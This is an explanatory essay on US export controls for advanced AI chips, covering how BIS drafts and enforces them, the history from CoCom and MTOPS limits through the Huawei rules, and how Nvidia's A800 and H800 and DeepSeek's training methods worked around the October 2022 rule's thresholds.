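# Writing export controls on AI chips that resist workarounds

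## What a chip export control says, and what it is for

An export control is a law that makes sellers get a government's permission before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments apply such laws to weapons and to "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China. These chips do the enormous amount of arithmetic needed to build and run AI models, and US firms such as Nvidia and AMD design many of the best ones.

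The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls, which it publishes in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it keep a list of controlled items and forbid their export without a licence. The Act also lets BIS skip the usual step of publishing a draft and collecting comments, as it did in January 2026 for its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Parts of the first chip rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), similarly took effect on 7 October, six days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register, and BIS took comments until December. BIS can therefore change a rule very fast, but the public sees the wording only once it is already law, or about to be.

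The wording matters so much because exports are allowed by default. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, which sets out the EAR's general prohibitions, a person may export without a licence unless the regulations affirmatively require one. Anything the text doesn't cover can lawfully be shipped, even if BIS would have wanted to stop it. A licence requirement is also less than a ban, because the seller must apply but BIS may still approve the export.

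### Item, destination, user and use

A rule can attach to four things.

- **The item.** A chip needs a licence if it meets the technical description in entry 3A090 of the US control list.
- **The destination.** That chip needs a licence if it is going to China, or to another country in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo.
- **The user.** A sale needs a licence if the buyer is on the Entity List, a US list of named foreign organisations.
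- **The use.** A part needs a licence if it will go into a supercomputer in China, whoever runs the machine.

BIS also counts conduct as a category, such as financing or freight forwarding that supports a weapons project. Most chip rules combine several of these categories. For example, a rule may cover a given chip sold to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the chip is going. Such a rule defines the "user" by ownership rather than by a list of names.

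An exporter can identify the item from a data sheet and the destination from a shipping order. Ownership takes research, and use happens later, on someone else's premises. The law reflects this difference. The general prohibition on sending listed items to listed countries has no knowledge requirement, while the one on forbidden users and uses applies to a person who "knowingly" exports, so its reach depends on what counts as knowing.

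"Knowledge" has a broader meaning in the EAR than in ordinary speech. It includes both being sure of a fact and "an awareness of a high probability" that the fact is true or will become true. Investigators may infer that awareness when a seller consciously disregards what it has been told or deliberately avoids finding out. In *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), BIS proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" and adding a test of what a reasonable person would have known. The current definition keeps "high probability", so a seller who thinks a forbidden use is only slightly more likely than not can arguably still ship.

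The phrase still has force. In July 2025 the Justice Department and BIS reached a $140 million resolution with a maker of chip-design software over its exports to China. According to NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), the BIS part of that settlement depended on what the company had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule on remote access (renting computing power in someone else's data centre without receiving the chips) uses the same definition. Knowledge also matters after the sale, because nobody may finance, store, resell or service an item they know was exported in breach of the rules.

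### How BIS answers an application

When a seller applies for a licence, the Departments of Defense, Energy and State may review the application alongside BIS. BIS says the Department of Defense is concerned mainly with items controlled for national security or regional stability, and BIS chose regional stability as the legal ground for the chip rules. The reviewers use a published policy as their starting point.

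Under a **presumption of denial**, reviewers refuse a license unless the applicant shows why the sale should be an exception. Under a **presumption of approval**, they grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse. Under **case-by-case review**, they start with no presumption and weigh the facts of the particular sale.

All three stood side by side in the June 2026 text of the eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, the government's online copy of the section that covers AI chips:

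| Export to China | Review policy, June 2026 |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked beside an AI processor), for a company with its headquarters and ultimate parent outside China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries | Presumption of approval |
| The same memory, for any other company | Presumption of denial |
| AI chips below set limits on calculating power and memory bandwidth, if the exporter supplies a list of certifications | Case-by-case review |
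| Other AI chips under the same control | Presumption of denial |

The same memory, shipped to the same Chinese city, could meet opposite presumptions depending on who owned the buyer.

A change in how licence applications are reviewed can greatly change a control's effect, even if its technical limits stay the same. Nvidia's H200 chip needed a licence for China both before and after the January 2026 rule, which moved it from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because firms are more likely to apply when they do not expect a refusal. By the same logic, much of the effect of a presumption of denial comes from deterring applications, so counting refusals would understate it.

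### Letters to single companies, and chips made abroad

BIS can impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule by sending a company an **is-informed letter**, which tells it that named items or transactions now require a licence. Venable's *BIS Issues Guidance* (2024) explains that each letter sets its own scope and review policy, and that a company that goes ahead without permission violates the EAR. Under many of the end-use controls, once BIS informs the exporter, even a shipment in transit has to stop until a licence arrives.

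The letters can cover items that are on no control list. BIS used them this way in 2022, when it wrote to chip companies before publishing the October rule. Nvidia and AMD received theirs at the end of August, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*. Letters appeal to a regulator worried about workarounds because it can name a product in one within days of the product's launch. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, and a competitor with a similar product may not receive one. A lawyer named Fischer complained of this unequal treatment at a defence industry conference, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). BIS has kept the method, and its remote-access rule of November 2026 also allows it to impose the licence requirement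 by informing a party directly, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Another problem is that most of the chips are made outside the United States. In 2022 the country fabricated about 12 percent of the world's semiconductors and none of the most advanced ones. A chip designed in California can go from a factory in Taiwan to a Chinese buyer without entering US territory. The **foreign direct product rule** extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Because the rule depends on how a product was made, it can apply to a chip with no American parts. A separate rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content. The foreign direct product rule reaches far in this industry because, according to the *American Journal of International Law* article, every high-end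 chip in the world has some connection to the United States, directly or through its suppliers. The October 2022 rule created two new foreign direct product rules, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers.

### What the controls are meant to prevent

BIS said in October 2022 that its controls were meant to restrict China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including the design of nuclear weapons, and for surveillance that abuses human rights. Because these are all uses, it might seem enough to control uses and leave civilian buyers alone.

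A companion to the chip control covers Americans who help Chinese chip factories. Older controls of that kind applied only when a person knew that the work served a forbidden end. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, had made those ends harder to recognise. If sellers cannot tell a weapons laboratory's order from a search engine company's, a rule that depends on their knowledge will rarely apply. The same reasoning supports controlling chips by their technical power, because their use is hard to identify.

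A second purpose of the controls is to keep the United States ahead in technologies such as AI. Shortly before the rule came out, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the country should hold "as large a lead as possible" in such technologies. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls of 2022 to 2024 by Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher, quotes him. It was published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. By January 2026 this second purpose had become the more prominent one. BIS spoke of maintaining technological superiority and American leadership in AI, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said in a BIS press release that selling the H200 to China under conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

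Whether a sale defeats the purpose of a chip rule depends partly on which purpose one has in mind, and officials have not stated that purpose consistently. Selling a thousand fast chips to a Chinese company that makes shopping recommendations is harmless if the concern is missiles, but it may be harmful if the concern is China's overall standing in AI.

Even when the purpose of a control is settled, computing power is hard to restrict because buyers can combine weaker chips. A buyer who cannot get 1,000 chips of a given speed can get the same total computing power from 1,250 chips that are a fifth slower, though the larger set needs more electricity and wiring and runs less efficiently. According to CSIS, one oversight of the 2022 rule was that its drafters underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

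A chip's usefulness for AI also depends on more than its speed of calculation. Suppose a job requires a chip to do *W* calculations at a rate *R*, read *D* bytes from its memory at a rate *B*, and exchange *X* bytes with other chips at a rate *N*. The job then takes at least as long as the largest of *W/R*, *D/B* and *X/N*. If reading from memory is the slowest step, reducing *R* may make no difference. Engineers call the mismatch between fast processors and slower memory the "memory wall", and it is why high-bandwidth memory is valuable. CSIS gives the speed of high-bandwidth memory as 3.35 terabytes a second, more than 130 times the 25 gigabytes a second it gives for conventional memory. The slowest step varies from job to job, so no single number ranks chips correctly for all jobs.

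### Why a sharp line goes wrong

Export rules nevertheless rely heavily on numbers, because a seller can check a number. BIS's definitions include the example of an imaginary product that is controlled at 400 MHz but not at 399 MHz.

In an invented chip rule of the same kind, BIS gives every chip a speed rating and requires a licence to export any chip rated 1,000 or above to China. BIS fears a cluster with a combined rating of 1,000,000, made of chips with fast memory and fast links. Five chips are on the market or soon will be.

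| Invented chip | Rating | Memory and links | Useful for the feared cluster? | Line at 1,000 | Line at 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagship | 1,400 | Fast | Yes | Licence | Licence |
| Film-rendering card | 1,050 | Slow | No | Licence | Licence |
| Trimmed flagship | 999 | Fast | Yes | Free | Licence |
| Games card | 800 | Slow | No | Free | Licence |
| Twice-trimmed flagship | 699 | Fast | Yes | Free | Free |

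With the line at 1,000, the rule stops the film-rendering card, which poses no threat. Lawyers call this over-inclusion. The rule also lets through the trimmed flagship, which is under-inclusion. The trimmed flagship exists because of the rule. Its maker could not sell the 1,400 version in China without a licence, but regains the whole market by giving up 29 percent of the speed. A chip at 999 performs almost the same as one at 1,000 but doesn't need a licence, so any competent manufacturer will aim for the number just below the line.

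The buyer needs 1,002 trimmed chips for the cluster instead of 715 flagships, so the rule has raised the cost by about 40 percent. Whether the rule has failed depends on whether it was meant to prevent the cluster or to make it more expensive.

Lowering the threshold to 700 catches both the trimmed flagship and the games card, and the maker responds with a chip rated 699. The cluster now takes 1,431 chips, twice the original number. Each step down raises the buyer's costs and blocks more harmless trade. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because the rating is only a proxy for the danger.

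Adding link speed as a second measure helps, but only somewhat. A rule covering only chips that are fast *and* have fast links would exempt the film-rendering card, but a designer could avoid the rule by reducing whichever feature the customer will miss least. Covering chips that are fast *or* have fast links would mean that reducing one feature was no longer enough, but the rule would again cover the film-rendering card, along with ordinary networking chips.

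### Avoidance, evasion and the gaps in between

The maker of the 999 chip has broken no law. This is **avoidance**, which means arranging a product or deal to comply with the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. **Evasion** means breaking the rule and hiding it, for example by smuggling flagship chips or naming a false buyer on the paperwork. More inspectors and heavier fines can reduce evasion but not avoidance, which BIS can address only by changing the wording, writing a letter or accepting the result. For a rule on uses, the line between the two can depend on the definition of knowledge. A seller who genuinely doesn't know that a customer will use the chips in a forbidden way has not broken the rule, but one who deliberately didn't ask may have broken it.

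Harithas and Schumacher, writing for CSIS, divide the controls' weaknesses into three types. *Technical gaps* occur when drafters measure the wrong thing, such as processor speed but not memory, or rely on a fixed criterion that the technology makes ineffective. *Legal circumvention* occurs when companies comply with the law as written but keep products just under a threshold or supply equipment from factories the rule does not cover. *Illegal evasion* includes smuggling and similar violations, with some bulk orders worth more than $100 million. They find all three in the 2022 rule and, in new forms, after the 2023 revision.

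The division is useful because it separates a drafting error from a company's response to it and from crime, but the categories overlap. Legal circumvention usually relies on a technical gap, so one chip can illustrate both. Harithas and Schumacher also list under technical gaps the chance that a manufacturer might understate a chip's link speed, which looks more like false paperwork. They list under illegal evasion the possibility that Chinese firms would obtain chips through subsidiaries abroad, although they say the 2022 controls were aimed mainly at entities inside China. To the extent that the wording did not cover those subsidiaries, their purchases were legal avoidance. BIS's chip rules now take into account where the parent company is headquartered, and a subsidiary that makes the same purchase today without the required licence is taking part in a violation.

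## Computer controls before AI chips, from CoCom to Huawei (1949 to 2021)

The United States limited computer exports for decades before it wrote a rule for AI chips, and buyers got around the limits for much of that time. In 1949, it and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep military and dual-use technology from the Soviet bloc. The members, which included most NATO countries and Japan, met in Paris to agree on lists of restricted goods. CoCom was not based on a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. It closed in 1994.

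A member could ask for an exception to sell a listed item by showing that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to reach a military user. During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions each year. One let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, and those machines probably improved Soviet missile guidance.

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom in the *Texas National Security Review*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) find that the controls kept expanding, that the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology anyway, and that enforcement divided the allies. In the 1980s, for example, the US Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Using documents from a Soviet defector, it calculated that the US lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the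 mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union stayed behind mainly because its planned economy could not absorb what its agents stole. They expect controls on China to work less well, since Chinese firms are much better at absorbing technology. They concede that CoCom plausibly helped preserve the Western lead, and that its effect is hard to separate from that of Soviet inefficiency.

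The best-known breach of CoCom's rules came to light in 1987, when US intelligence analysts noticed that Soviet submarines had unusually quiet propellers. Investigators found that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, had sold Soviet buyers advanced computer-controlled milling machines. The firms evaded rules that already covered these machines, so better drafting would not have prevented the sales. Toshiba had previously refused to sell, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. The French government defended those sales partly by arguing that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits.

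CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is looser. It keeps a common control list, but each member decides for itself what to license, and the agreement names no target country.

### Limits that ordinary computers kept passing

Computer export controls in the 1990s relied on composite theoretical performance, an estimate of a machine's maximum speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the limit that had defined a supercomputer in 1992.

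The department raised the supercomputer limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, and in January 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Exports to Tier 2, which included much of Latin America and Africa, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. For Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy essentially nothing.

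The double limit in Tier 3 was an early test of a control based on the user, and it went badly. Exporters had to decide whether a customer was military. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, states that in 1997 several machines reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user without a licence. The Chinese case involved a Sun Microsystems computer that a Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold to a military research institute, and China sent it back. Congress responded with a law that made exporters notify the government before selling such machines to Tier 3 countries and gave agencies ten days to object. The law also required officials to inspect the machines after delivery, and by January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections.

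Meanwhile the limit itself kept moving:

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers in China and Russia (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 76% |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 63% |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 40% |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 204% |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 124% |

The limit grew 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months. The Bureau of Export Administration, renamed BIS in 2002, had told Congress in 1997 that microprocessor power doubled every 18 months, and concluded, "We cannot control the uncontrollable." It expected a single chip to reach 2,000 MTOPS, the military limit, in 1998, and thought that video game machines might soon do the same.

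Officials therefore set each limit by looking at what would soon be on sale. The August 2000 increase took effect that October through the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), which also abolished the separate military limit. The government expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so it set the limit at 28,000. But under the new law, the matching change in the notification requirement could not take effect for six months, until late February 2001, and by then President Clinton had already announced the increase to 85,000.

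GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) objected that a machine could be widely available and still be dangerous. A study for the Defense and Commerce Departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on machines between the old limit of 20,000 and the new limit. The President's report justifying the change mentioned only 22 applications and did not assess what any of them would mean for US security. The bureau had argued in its 1997 testimony that a computer's speed made little difference to weapons design below 7,000 MTOPS, and that a limit low enough to catch the machines weapons designers used would also catch PCs sold in ordinary shops. If so, no limit could have been both safe and enforceable, but the auditors were right that the government had not done the analysis to show this.

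### Clusters

The same audit found a more basic problem. The controls applied to single machines, but buyers could link many of them together. A technical committee advising the Commerce Department reported in May 1999 that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed the figure in February 2000. This speed was two and a half times the limit the government set that August. A research centre in India, a Tier 3 country, had a similar kind of cluster, though the auditors did not give its speed. A congressional committee had also reported in 1999 that Chinese users were linking weaker machines.

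Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told the auditors that a cluster was harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, its operators had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data by hand. But the skill needed to build one was available worldwide, including in China and India.

A better formula for rating single machines would not have solved this. The advisory committee examined three alternatives to MTOPS, and GAO found that none dealt with clustering. Another idea was to control the switches and cables that connect computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that critics said this equipment was cheap and also sold by other countries, while the industry thought only some proprietary, high-end networks could be controlled. In 2001 a commission at CSIS recommended dropping the computer controls. Clinton had also supported ending them that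 January, but the law Congress had passed after the 1997 sales required him to keep them.

### A new formula in 2006

The government eventually replaced the measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), which took effect on 24 April, adopted **adjusted peak performance** (APP), a formula that the Wassenaar members had agreed in December 2005. It counts only calculations on long, 64-bit numbers, the kind that scientific simulations need, and weights them by type of processor:

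APP = 0.9 × *V* + 0.3 × *N*

Here *V* is the peak rate of the machine's vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and *N* is the peak rate of its other processors, both in trillions of calculations a second. BIS set the limit at 0.75 "weighted teraflops", the unit of the result. A computer with only vector processors therefore reached the limit at about 0.83 trillion calculations a second, while one with no vector processors reached it at 2.5 trillion.

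The weights reflected BIS's view that vector supercomputers were much more valuable for national security work than machines built with cheap, common chips, a difference MTOPS had failed to capture. MTOPS also counted calculations on short numbers, which ordinary chips could by then do quickly for sound and video, so it overstated those chips' scientific power by as much as a factor of two. APP left these calculations out. That made sense for a rule aimed at weapons simulation, but it would have made APP a poor guide to AI chips, which do most of their calculations on short numbers.

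BIS chose 0.75 partly because China already had clusters of commodity parts on the Top500 list of the world's fastest computers. It saw no point in controlling computing power that China could build for itself, and it did not try to stop clustering. The new limit still covered specialised machines but released the rest. Since 1999 officials had also considered measuring memory bandwidth or the speed of the links between processors. BIS said that these alternatives either were hard to define or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers than MTOPS did. The formula it chose was easier to calculate but ignored both memory and links.

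### Huawei and the chips made abroad

The next important rules targeted a single buyer, Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. On 16 May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the Entity List, and it added 46 more affiliates that August. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) cites an indictment that accused Huawei of breaking US law and deceiving investigators.

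The listing required a licence for goods "subject to the EAR", which covers goods from the United States but only some of those made elsewhere. Huawei designed many of its own chips and had factories in Asia make them, and these factories were its main source of advanced chips. Although they used American equipment, most of the chips they made for Huawei were not subject to the EAR, so Huawei could lawfully keep buying them.

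BIS's first fix took effect on 15 May 2020. According to Davis Polk's *U.S. Government Tightens Export Control Direct Products U.S. Technologies*, it extended the foreign direct product rule to chip designs and chips for Huawei that were produced with listed American technology or equipment. But the rule covered only items that Huawei had itself "produced or developed". Huawei could still buy a phone processor designed by another company, even if it was made in the same factory on the same equipment. EMSNow's *U.S. Commerce Department Imposes New Restrictions on Huawei* identifies the "produced or developed" test as the main thing BIS removed three months later.

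The second repair, on 17 August 2020, applied regardless of who had designed the chip. Sellers now needed a licence if they knew that Huawei was the purchaser, the end user or an intermediate recipient, or that the chip would go into any part or equipment that Huawei had produced, purchased or ordered. The latter condition covered chips sent straight to a contract manufacturer that was building Huawei's products.

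| Chip for Huawei | May 2019 | May 2020 | August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in the United States | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Designed by Huawei, made abroad with listed US equipment | Usually free | Licence | Licence |
| Designed by another company, made abroad with listed US equipment | Usually free | Usually free | Licence |

BIS said that the August rule was meant to stop Huawei's "attempts to circumvent" the controls, as quoted in Covington's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology Abroad* (2020). But to the extent that Huawei was buying chips outside the May wording, this was avoidance and broke no rule. The first gap lasted a year and the second about three months. BIS could close the second gap quickly because it only had to remove a condition from an existing rule.

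The August rule also listed 38 more affiliates, more than half of them cloud-computing businesses, because BIS expected Huawei to use them to evade the controls. The rule ended a temporary licence that had let companies keep supporting existing Huawei equipment. Companies and trade associations had warned that ending the licence would especially hurt rural America and leave phones without security updates. BIS kept a narrow permission for the security work.

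The new wording still depended on knowing who the buyer was, and Huawei later reportedly used shell companies to get chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. The rule also applied only to Huawei and its listed affiliates, so any other Chinese company could order the same chip from the same factory. Huawei also built 5G base stations with older types of chip, and in 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. Lind and Mastanduno take this as a sign that controls may speed up Chinese innovation. But the phone came three years after the August rule, so the controls may also have delayed Huawei.

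### What the drafters of 2022 could have known

Anyone writing a chip rule in 2022 could have learned from this history that fixed limits become outdated. Ordinary computers caught up with each MTOPS limit, and officials had to raise it or control goods that were already widely sold. A government that wants to hold China at a fixed level of computing power may prefer to keep its limit unchanged, but the limit then covers more ordinary products each year, and the pressure to raise it grows.

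The other lesson was that many small machines can replace a large one. AI developers routinely split one job across thousands of chips, so a limit on each chip cannot cap a cluster's total computing power unless the rule also restricts the number of chips or the links between them.

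## The October 2022 rule and the chips built to fit it

The first rule for AI chips limited both their computing power and the links between them. The US government first set out this test in private letters. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to send China or Russia its A100, a leading chip for AI data centres, or the H100, its forthcoming successor. The stated reason, quoted in ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China*, was the risk of a "military end use" or "military end user". AMD said it could no longer sell its MI250 in China but believed its MI100 was unaffected, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*. Nvidia warned investors it could lose up to $400 million in sales, Fortune (2022) reported.

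Nvidia's letter covered the two named chips and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips, Converge Digest reported. Nvidia therefore knew from August what form the test would take. In November it confirmed that it was selling a new chip for China, the A800, which had gone into production in the third quarter. That could mean the calendar quarter, which ended a week before BIS published its rule on 7 October, or Nvidia's financial quarter, which ended three weeks after. In either case, Nvidia probably used the formula in the is-informed letter to start work on the A800 before the rule was published.

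### Two limits and the word "and"

The published rule put the letter's test into ECCN 3A090. As the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the entry, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both of these conditions:

- peak operations per second, in trillions (TOPS), × bit length of the numbers ≥ 4,800
- total data rate to and from other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s)

Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so the first condition multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip works with several lengths, its highest score counts.

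The drafters anticipated several workarounds. A maker could not avoid the rule by understating a chip's speed, because the rule used the highest figure in the maker's own manual or brochure. It could not avoid the rule by slowing the links with a setting that the customer might reverse, because the rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the restricted speed. Splitting a powerful chip into several small ones on the same circuit board would not work either, because the regulations define an integrated circuit broadly enough to count the whole board, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A computer containing even one controlled chip also needed a licence.

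Commenters complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation", and BIS later agreed that the rule's calculation was ambiguous. The second condition excluded traffic between a chip and its working memory, so memory bandwidth did not affect the result of the test.

The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia rates it at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, or 4 percent above the limit. Its links run at 600 GB/s, exactly the limit. The A800 appeared to be the same chip with 400 GB/s links, according to a Chinese distributor's specification reported in eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. The A800 met only one condition, so Nvidia could ship it without a licence under 3A090.

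Nvidia treated the H100 the same way, and the H800 became public in March 2023. The company declined to say how the two differed. A chip industry source in China told Reuters reporters Nellis and Lee that the H800's transfer rate was about half the H100's. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* converted this to about 300 GB/s, apparently by halving the A100's 600 instead of the H100's 900. The most reliable of the three figures is 400 GB/s, given in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, which had to write software to work around the limit.

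The table compares the rule with a version that replaces "and" with "or". The table includes the RTX 4090, an Nvidia gaming card that also scores above 4,800.

| Chip | Computing score | Links (GB/s) | Licence for China, with "and" | Licence for China, with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
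| RTX 4090 | Above 4,800 | Far below 600 | No | Yes |

Chinese companies could freely buy the H800 but not the A100, even though the H800 had about three times the computing power. The rule set no upper limit on the computing power of a chip with slow links, so Nvidia could keep complying by slowing the links on its chips as they became more powerful.

Nvidia kept the A800's main links below the 600 GB/s limit. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* raised the possibility that this was to leave room for a 500 GB/s version the following year. A more mundane explanation is that the limit applied to all of a chip's connections added together, so the main links could not use all of it.

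### Why the drafters tested the links

Chips that train a large AI model together must repeatedly exchange results, so slower links can lengthen training. A gaming card mostly works alone and has little use for a fast link. A link test therefore lets regulators use a number from the data sheet, instead of a statement from the buyer, to judge whether a chip was designed for large clusters.

The test did keep gaming cards outside the controls, including the RTX 4090, which would have needed a licence in 2022 if the rule had been based on computing power alone. CSET writes that the government did not want to control consumer gaming chips.

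The rule's weakness was that slower links delay training only when the chips have to wait for data. Suppose a job on H100s takes 100 hours of calculation and 40 hours of communication. If the chips calculate and communicate in turn, the job takes 140 hours. The H800's links run at 400/900 of the H100's speed, so communication takes 90 hours and the job takes 190, or 36 percent longer. But if engineers can make the chips communicate while they calculate, the job takes 100 hours on either chip, because the 90 hours of communication fit within the 100 hours of calculation. With perfect overlap, the H800 falls behind only if the H100 would have needed more than about 44 hours of communication. Even then, engineers can try to send less data.

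In real jobs the overlap is imperfect, and some of the data travels between machines over separate network equipment. The example still shows why cutting a chip's link speed by more than half can reduce its usefulness by much less.

### DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a large language model on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, in machines of eight chips each. Full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour), according to a passage from DeepSeek's paper quoted in *DeepResearchEval* (2026). That is about 57 days with every chip running. The model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

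DeepSeek first avoided some of the communication between chips. A common method called tensor parallelism splits individual calculations among several chips, which must then keep exchanging partial results. DeepSeek saved enough memory to do without this method. It put different layers of the model on different chips. The model also has sub-networks called "experts", only a few of which process each token, and DeepSeek spread these across eight machines.

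Tokens still had to travel to experts on other machines, which created heavy traffic. DeepSeek hid the delay with a scheduling method called DualPipe, which sends data for one batch while the chips calculate on another. DualPipe feeds batches into the chain of layers from both ends, so there is nearly always some calculation to overlap with the traffic. DeepSeek also wrote its own code for traffic between machines and reserved part of each chip's processing capacity to run it. The company reports that the main kinds of communication could be "fully hidden" this way.

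DeepSeek also put eight network cards in each machine, each running at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, which *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* describes as a way to make up for the slower links. The limit in 3A090 applied to the chip, so a buyer could recover some of the lost speed with other equipment.

The processing capacity reserved for communication could not be used for training, and DualPipe needed extra memory for a second copy of the model's parameters. But workarounds also come to need fewer resources over time. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, feeding data from both ends later turned out to be unnecessary.

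DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that the link limit did not stop a skilled Chinese developer from training a large model. It doesn't show how much harder the limit made training, because there was no matching run on H100s. DeepSeek designed the model and software around the H800, and the limit might have slowed a different model or a much larger cluster more. The GPU-hours also leave out earlier experiments and the engineers' time. The limit may still have slowed other companies if few of them could have done the same work.

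### The supercomputer control

The October 2022 rule did not depend on 3A090 alone. It also required a licence for many less powerful chips and computers if the exporter knew that they would go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that could reach, within 41,600 cubic feet,

- 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or
- 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers.

A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second. The volume equals 6,400 square feet of racks 6.5 feet high, or 400 racks of the four-by-four-foot size that BIS used as its example.

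The supercomputer control could cover the A800. A lower entry on the control list, 3A991, included chips with at least 8 TOPS *or* links of at least 150 GB/s. These chips did not normally need a licence for China, but they did if the seller knew they were for a supercomputer there. BIS thus applied a much wider "or" test to chips going to a dangerous use than the "and" test it applied to chips in general. Because the limit applied to the whole system, it also addressed the kind of clusters that had undermined the computer controls of the 1990s.

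The supercomputer control was difficult to apply because it depended on what the seller knew about how the product would be used. BIS expected 1,600 extra licence applications a year from its new chip and computer entries, but only five from the section that contained both the supercomputer control and a similar control on chip factories. Applications for either use faced a presumption of denial in most cases, which would have discouraged some sellers from applying. Even so, five is very few for a control meant to catch what the chip limits missed.

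Commenters raised several doubts, which the Bureau of Industry and Security answered in October 2023:

- **Later upgrades.** A buyer could install a computer below the limit and quietly enlarge it with parts from other suppliers. A statement that the buyer had signed at the time of sale would then be out of date. The commenter wanted a published list of supercomputer sites. BIS said that it would keep adding such organisations to the Entity List, and that sellers should evaluate the information that reached them in the normal course of business.
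- **Breadth.** One commenter said that the threshold was easy to reach and that the control could stop the sale of an ordinary laptop if someone used it in a supercomputer. BIS replied that its technical limits were clear.
- **Boundaries.** Another asked what BIS meant by "closely coupled" processors. BIS said that it meant processors in one location with a high-speed connection, and that computers linked over long distances through the internet did not count.
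- **Storage.** Asked about standalone data storage, BIS wrote that it was not a component of a computer and, in the next sentence, that it was a "component" for the purposes of part of the control.
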